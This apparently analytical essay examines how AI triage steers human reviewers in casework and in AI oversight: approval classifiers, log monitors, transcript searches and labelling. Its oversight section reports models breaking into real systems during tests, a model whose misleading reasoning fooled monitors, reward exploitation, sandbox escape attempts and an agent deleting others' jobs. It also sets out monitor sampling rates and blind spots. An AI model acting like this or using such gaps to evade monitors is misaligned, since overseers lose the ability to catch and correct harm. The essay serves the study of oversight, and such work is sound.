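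This answers Green's first objection better than his second. Suppose an agency's software would wrongly refuse 500 people a year, and its reviewers correct 150 of those refusals. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the reviewers have spared 150 people a wrong refusal. But suppose the agency adopted the software only because there would be reviewers, and its old process wrongly refused 200 people a year. Then 350 people are wrongly refused instead of 200, even though the reviewers are just as good in both cases.

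A survey of policies can't establish which situation is more common. The promise of human review probably makes some tools easier to adopt, since institutions refer to it whenever critics object, but that doesn't show they would have rejected the tools without it.

Green's proposal also has a practical difficulty, because an agency would need evidence about its reviewers before using the tool on real claims. Colorado's trial on old unemployment claims shows that an agency can gather some of that evidence in advance. A similar trial with deliberately faulty drafts would test whether adjudicators notice mistakes, as the law relies on them to do.

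## What follows for people who oversee AI systems?

An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, so AI companies use other AI systems to choose what people see. This puts the people who oversee AI in a similar position to visa officers. AI now sorts at least four kinds of material for them: requests for approval, logs of agents' work, transcripts of safety tests, and the ratings that companies use to train new models.

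### Requests for approval

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used to stop and ask the user before doing anything that might cause damage. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

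An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

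We would expect that decline from the prevalence effect, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. They also were not risking their own code, so the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several Claude Code plans. It works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder.
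2. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before the final decision.
4. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

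For example, an engineer asks the agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

The longer second check reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous ones through. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the share it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second check could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

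Codex has a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a request to act outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, goes to a second AI agent instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stay inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
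| Go to the AI reviewer | 720 |
| The AI reviewer rejects | 7 |
| Reach the user | 3 |

Under the old arrangement, the user would have had to decide on 720 of the 10,000 actions. The sandbox and the AI reviewer now settle all but three, which are left to the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the AI reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Flagged logs

Companies also check agents' work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual process. A separate AI model, called a monitor, reads the record of what an agent did and flags anything suspicious. People then examine the flagged records and decide what to do.

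One of Anthropic's monitors reads every output of a certain kind from common agent tools. Another reads more of the context but covers only a sample, at rates that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. The last column below shows how many times an agent would have to misbehave before the second monitor had a 95% chance of reading at least one instance, if the sampling is random:

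| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic in which the AI uses tools | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Even then, the monitor would have to flag the instance. After a further filter for false positives, about 50 records a week reach people.

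OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of records in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Staff reviewed the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts it raised, many of which came from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the most severe alert. OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported themselves. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

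To measure how much a monitor misses, companies feed it invented records of harmful behaviour. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many reach a person through the later filters. The difference could be large. If a monitor flags 90% of the records, the next filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, only about half lead to action.

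People can also dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for faults in training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns a score. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Training these reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI would have made the problem worse, because their error was the opposite of automation bias.

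### Test transcripts

Companies run large numbers of safety tests on a model before releasing it, and researchers can read only a fraction of the transcripts. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A researcher who uses an AI's scores to choose transcripts and then reads only that AI's summaries of them is relying on the same AI twice.

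In 2026, Anthropic's search for past incidents showed how an AI's selection of cases can fail. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during some hacking exercises because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. To move quickly, it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

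The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these included a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the incident in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate. Reading the selected transcripts more closely would not have revealed it.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Its designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

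### Suggested labels in training data

Companies also pay people to label the data used to train models. To save time, an AI often fills in a label first and a person corrects it, which researchers call pre-annotation. Beck and colleagues tested this kind of work in their emissions experiment. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment shows which wrong suggestions people failed to correct, but not how much the suggestions changed their labels overall.

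The usual remedy for careless labelling is to ask several people and take the majority answer. This works when their mistakes are random. Beck and colleagues cite research suggesting that mistakes made without AI suggestions are mostly random, whereas those made with them follow more of a pattern. The effect on a majority vote of three can be worked out from the experiment's results, assuming that all three people see the same suggestion, judge it separately and are equally good at spotting the error:

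| Error in the AI's suggestion | Survives one person | Survives a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a typing mistake | 18% | 9% |
| Requires knowledge of the rules | 69% | 77% |

Voting halves the first kind of error and slightly increases the second. The three people would also usually agree with each other, which a company that measured quality by agreement might take as a good sign.

Biased labels can then affect the next model. In one common method, people compare two answers from an AI, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer a score r, so that:

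P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, so people would split evenly between them. If the screen marks A as the AI's choice and 60% of people then choose it, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Its training data don't show whether people liked A or followed the suggestion. If the suggestions tend to favour long answers, the company will train its next model to write long answers. If that model makes the next round of suggestions, the bias can reinforce itself, as it did in Ensign and colleagues' model of police patrols.

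None of the research described here measured this whole loop, but there is good evidence for its last step, in which a faulty score changes a model's behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training after a model began adding many caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company also deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. But these faults were in training tasks, not in people's ratings, and a slight preference for long answers would presumably do much less damage.

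### How far the comparison with casework holds

The influence of a label seems likely to carry over to AI triage, since reviewers learn from the flag what to look for before they have read anything. The direction of that influence is harder to predict. Someone who reads 50 flagged records a week might search each one for signs of misconduct, or might have seen so many false alarms that they dismiss a real one. A company could find out by showing some reviewers the same records without the flags.

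Referral works in a similar way. An engineer might take an agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study apparently did with a missing AI score. These silences are getting longer, since Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

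The problem of unseen cases can be worse for AI systems than in a visa office, because a single setting can hide millions of cases. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for about 133 million exchanges between its models and the contractors who gave feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to ai.rud.is.

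Four differences make the overseer's job harder than the visa officer's. The first is volume. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,500 people a full year, and some of the runs behind the hacking incidents lasted more than ten hours.

Reviewing cases and checking AI agents also differ in how long a decision can wait. Rosa's officer can ask for more papers and decide her case later, but a check on an agent has to finish before the command runs, or it can only find damage that has already happened.

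AI oversight also has no applicant who might complain about a wrong decision. If an officer wrongly refuses Rosa's visa, she knows and may complain, which gives the office some evidence that doesn't depend on its triage. In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent is a person who notices the harm. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

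### Two checks with the same blind spot

The fourth difference is that one AI often checks another much like it. Anthropic's monitors and its approval classifier are themselves versions of Claude. If both models misread a situation in the same way, the second check adds little.

Suppose two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is:

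P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each check misses 10%, the results for 1,000 harmful actions are:

| Correlation between misses | Actions missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

A company that tested each check separately and multiplied the results would expect 10 harmful actions to get through. With a correlation of 0.5, more than 50 would get through.

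Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers can be used to estimate this correlation for one pair of checks, a person and a classifier. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The correlation is only about 0.09, but it reduced the number of the classifier's misses that testers caught by more than half. The difference between 15% and 5% is probably not due to chance, although one or two confusing commands could explain it if many testers saw the same ones.

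Two versions of the same AI could plausibly share more blind spots than a person and an AI do, but none of the figures here measures that. The best evidence is a single case, the most serious of the hacking incidents, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning contained repeated claims that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents tested but would have missed this one because the reasoning misled them too.

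The monitors may have erred because of what they read, not because they lacked ability. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier reasoning. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is like an officer who learns about Rosa's finances only from a summary, except that the monitor is reading an account written by the model it is examining.

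This is one reason Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the Claude Code classifier. It found that including them, along with the results of the agent's commands, made the classifier worse at catching agents that went too far. Even without the explanations, Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have blocked only two of the three main incidents. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests, but the company built them after it knew what had happened.

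### The alternative to triage

Much of this criticism compares AI triage with careful human review, which rarely happens. Without triage, people would have read few of the 481 million transcripts, and the three incidents that Anthropic found within a day might have gone unnoticed. If each incident had been a single transcript, a random sample of 1,000 of the original 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

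Users also find ways to avoid approving every request. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off. For these users, a classifier is much better than no check, even if it misses 17% of dangerous actions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky tasks, and because an AI graded the harm.

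Fewer requests could make people pay more attention to those that remain. When OpenAI built an AI that checks programmers' code, it let the tool miss slightly more faults in return for fewer false alarms, arguing that people bypass a system that raises too many. The argument is sensible, but a miss matters more when nobody else checks. A programmer may still read the code that the tool passes, whereas an agent's user usually won't see a command that the classifier has allowed.

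Triage is easier to justify when it replaces a tired person clicking "approve" than when it replaces someone who would have read the request properly. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

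## Which safeguards reduce the influence of triage, and at what cost?

The obvious safeguard is to have the officer read Rosa's bank statements and covering letter and record a provisional decision before he learns that the software marked her file "complex". The label can't anchor that provisional decision, but he can still change his mind after seeing it, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much of the protection remains.

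### Deciding before seeing the AI's output

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

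The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% now chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the AI's answer, but 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. The bad advice seems to have made people doubt the evidence without persuading them of the opposite. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, judging first again made no real difference to the final decisions.

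Agudo and colleagues would let the person decide, use the AI only to warn of possible mistakes, and have an auditor or committee settle any disagreement between the two. Each disagreement would take at least one more person's time.

Professionals may hold on to a first judgement more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's flags immediately and reported 71% of the findings it had flagged. The other eight saw the flags only after recording a provisional diagnosis, and reported 65%. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the flags.

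That firmness had a drawback, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its flags immediately. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that judging first helps only if the AI is wrong fairly often. Judging first did not measurably lengthen the work, which took just over three minutes per image either way.

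Judging a case before seeing the AI's output seems to protect reviewers less when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate from an image and then saw an AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not that improved their answer, and moved further when they had to hurry. Inexperience may also weaken the protection. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people who had already interpreted radiographs became 4.8 percentage points less accurate after seeing incorrect AI feedback, and students 9.6 points less. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall.

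A trial with a very capable AI shows more clearly the drawbacks of having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who judged first also took 92 seconds (about 15%) longer per case. The same percentage would add about 70 minutes to the day of an officer who reviews 60 files at eight minutes each.

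Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinion. Triage software should therefore finish its assessment before it receives the officer's view, or it may repeat that view back to the officer.

For summaries, the equivalent safeguard is to show the documents first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 online shoppers an AI summary of product reviews either before or after some of the reviews. The summary had more influence when it came first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated the summary's effect on them. Buying a dog leash is very different from deciding an asylum claim, but the safeguard would have a similar drawback in asylum cases, because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript before the summary saves little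 time.

### Prompts that force people to think

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong, the results for identifying the ingredient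 were:

| | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing prompt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The prompts helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the bad suggestion. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people scored 57% with prompts and 56% without, so the prompts must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The three versions did not differ significantly, so an office might try the 30-second delay first. At sixty files a day, the delay would take half an hour.

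Participants found the systems with prompts more complex. They also tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worst with when the AI was wrong, so an office that chooses software by staff preference may remove the most useful prompts.

### Hiding or rewording the label

Hiding the label from officers keeps it from swaying them directly, but they also lose any accurate information it contains. A field trial in Colorado suggests how much that loss can matter.

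In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers randomly chose the households for which a team could see a risk score from 1 to 20. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose scores stayed hidden, though the teams investigated about the same share of both groups. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was barely statistically significant.

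The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Their notes suggest that with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. They also knew that the score came mostly from past records and took no account of the current allegation, so they could weigh the two together without counting the same evidence twice. Rosa's officer couldn't do that with the label "complex", which partly reflects her deposit. The Colorado result strongly supports showing reviewers an accurate score whose basis they understand, but it gives weaker support for showing them a vague label.

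Hiding the label also fails if officers can infer it from their queue, for example because they receive only complex files and have eighteen minutes for each instead of six.

Rewording the AI's output is a less drastic safeguard. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 954 people, nearly half of them clinicians, responded to calls about men in a mental health crisis by sending either medical help or the police. Some participants had a biased AI that was more likely to recommend the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. Their decisions became biased too when the AI's output was worded as an instruction ("you should call for police help"), but the bias disappeared when the same output appeared as a flag for "risk of violence".

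The milder wording also reduced the influence of good advice. An unbiased AI's recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, but an equivalent flag multiplied them by only 1.6. The flag had no clear effect on non-experts. Rewording therefore works best for labels that are often wrong, since it also makes reviewers less likely to follow accurate ones.

Few others have tested this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies on how an AI communicates its advice. Nobody seems to have tested Ly and colleagues' suggestion to give doctors symptoms instead of a suspected diagnosis. A visa note that gives the facts behind a label would at least let the officer check them. But a note that lists only the oddities is still one-sided, and a fair one would also mention Rosa's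 steady job.

### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

The safeguards described so far cover only files that reach a person. To check the rest, an agency needs a random audit sample of cases that receive full review regardless of their triage results.

Suppose the invented benefits agency draws 300 of its 9,000 unflagged claims and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 1%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but that still allows up to 90 wrong decisions among the 9,000. A handy approximation for a clean sample of n cases is:

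highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If a full review takes half an hour, the choice looks like this:

| Claims audited, no mistakes found | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes it allows among 9,000 | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 270 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 500 hours |

Smaller groups need their own samples because an average across everyone could hide serious mistakes about one group. If 300 audited claims are split equally among ten nationalities, each nationality has only 30. Even if none of those 30 contains an error, the true error rate for that nationality could be as high as about 10%.

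The arithmetic assumes that the auditor catches every mistake. If auditors catch only 70% of mistakes and find none in a sample of 300, there could still be about 130 wrong decisions, instead of 90. An auditor who sees "low risk, approved" before opening the file is exposed to the same influence as the original reviewer, so auditors should decide the claim again without seeing the label or the earlier decision.

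An audit measures mistakes but corrects only those in its sample, so the other 8,700 claimants benefit only if the agency changes its triage rules in response. It can also delay payment to people whom the software would have paid the same day, unless the agency pays first and audits afterwards. An audit is most likely to fail because managers drop it when they are busy, as happened with the sampling of visa decisions at Croydon.

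### Mixed queues and planted cases

Putting flagged and unflagged cases in one queue makes it harder for reviewers to guess which cases were flagged, and brings the mix of cases they see closer to that of all applications. The audit sample can supply some of the unflagged cases, but probably not enough. At the invented agency, where 35% of flagged claims had wrong drafts, caseworkers would need to review about 3,000 unflagged claims alongside the 1,000 flagged ones to bring the share of wrong drafts down to 10%, quadrupling their workload. The office would also lose some of the speed that comes from handling similar cases together.

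Planting cases with known answers is a cheaper safeguard. A manager adds invented applications to the queue, some with hidden faults and some that look suspicious but are honest, and counts how many the officers get right. This is one of the few ways to learn what reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues used it when they planted mammograms in a hospital's ordinary work. Enough planted faults can also make a rare problem more common in the queue, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

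When a manager plants errors to test reviewers, the result depends heavily on the kind of error. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most errors that looked like typing mistakes but missed most of those that required knowledge of the rules. An office that planted only misspelt names and wrong dates would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

The office should also be careful about scoring individual officers. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a success rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Pooling the results of forty officers gives a useful estimate for the office. Officers may learn to recognise the planted files, particularly if managers reuse them, and every planted file takes time from a real applicant.

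### Equal scrutiny for agreement and disagreement

If rejecting a label takes more work than accepting it, the remedy is to equalize the work. The officer would write a reason for every decision, and a manager would review the same share of acceptances and rejections.

Beck and colleagues required extra work only to reject a suggestion, and this did not lower overall accuracy. Requiring the same work to accept one would therefore remove a known pressure to agree with the software, but it might not produce more correct decisions, especially if the software is usually right.

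Reviewers' reasons for changing an assessment can help managers see how they use the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's. Some had changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Changing a rating because of an overlooked finding involves looking at the image again, while a change in confidence alone may just reflect reassurance.

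People don't always know what influenced them, though, and busy officers will soon start using stock phrases. Requiring every reason to cite a fact from the applicant's documents would make this harder. If writing reasons added one minute per file, an officer who handles sixty files a day would still lose an hour.

### Enough time to use the safeguards

Most of these measures work only if reviewers have enough time. An officer with two minutes can record a provisional decision before he sees the label, but it will be little more than a guess. The pathology experiment also suggests that he would then move further towards the software's answer.

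Raising the time allowed per file from eight minutes to twelve would cut an officer's day from sixty files to forty, so the office would have to hire 50% more officers or accept longer waits. A cheaper option is to exempt difficult files from the fixed target, so that an officer who telephones Rosa's employer doesn't have to rush the next applicant.

More time doesn't guarantee closer scrutiny. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so the time they spent didn't show whether they had noticed a problem. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which oversight techniques work in benefits decisions, and advise agencies to monitor whichever approach they choose.

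### Why override rates prove little

The figure that agencies can most easily monitor is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers reject the AI's suggestion. Here are two invented offices with the same rate:

| Per 1,000 cases | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions from the software | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 28 | 15 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 2 | 15 |
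| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 150 |

Two offices could both have a low rejection rate. In the first, the software is accurate and reviewers catch nearly all of its mistakes. In the second, reviewers reject a few suggestions almost at random, and the office makes as many wrong decisions as if they had rejected none. A higher rate wouldn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes either, since they may be rejecting good advice.

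Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite findings that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time and that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. An 18% risk might reasonably count as high if most other prisoners have a much lower one, so officials may be less passive than these figures make them look. Officials who change a rating also need a second person to validate the change, so some may agree with the tool just to avoid the extra step.

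*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Measuring this takes two rates, the share of wrong suggestions reviewers reject and the share of right ones they accept. Reviewers reject 93% of wrong suggestions in the first invented office and 10% in the second. An agency can estimate both rates from planted cases and blind audits.

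Records should also include more than the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting how often right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, most people rejected the AI's wrong rating, but fewer than half of them gave the right answer. An override rate would have made those rejections look like successful oversight.

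### A trial an agency could run

An agency could test whether its labels influence decisions by randomising which reviewers see them. Suppose a visa office has 40 officers and sorts applications into "routine" and "complex". For twelve weeks, it puts both kinds in one queue, assigns the files at random, and gives every officer the same time and checks. The software labels every file and stores the label, but only some officers can see it.

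The office should randomise officers instead of files. Wang and Baiocchi show that switching labels on and off from file to file gives biased results when reviewers adapt to the software. Ten officers would see labels throughout, ten would never see them, ten would start seeing them on staggered dates, and ten would stop.

The main comparison is between files that the software marked "complex":

steering = refusal rate with the label visible − refusal rate with the label hidden

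Because the office distributes the files at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the label. The office should make the same comparison for routine files, where the label's influence would probably lead to fewer refusals.

Refusals alone wouldn't show whether the steering was harmful. A panel should also decide a random sample of the files afresh, without seeing the labels or the officers' decisions. The office could then count wrong refusals and wrong grants. For 1,000 complex files in each group, the results might be:

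| | Label hidden | Label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 460 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong grants | 60 | 40 |

Here the label adds 20 correct refusals and 40 wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the office weighs refusing an honest visitor against granting a visa to someone who should not have received one. The office should record which documents officers open, whether they contact employers and how long they take, to see whether the label also affects their search for evidence.

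With only forty officers, the trial could miss a small effect. If officers' refusal rates on similar files typically differ by 8 percentage points, comparing 20 officers with 20 others would reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. Comparing the decisions of officers who switch before and after the switch would remove some of that variation. Officers who have used the labels for years may also remember what the labels stood for, so new recruits would be better suited to working without them.

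Hiding labels could do harm, as the Colorado trial shows. Security checks should therefore stay the same for everyone, and the office should agree in advance when it would stop the test. To test the queue's influence as well, the office could hide the label from two more groups of officers, giving one group only complex files and the other a mixture. If the two groups refused complex files at different rates, the queue itself would be influencing their decisions.
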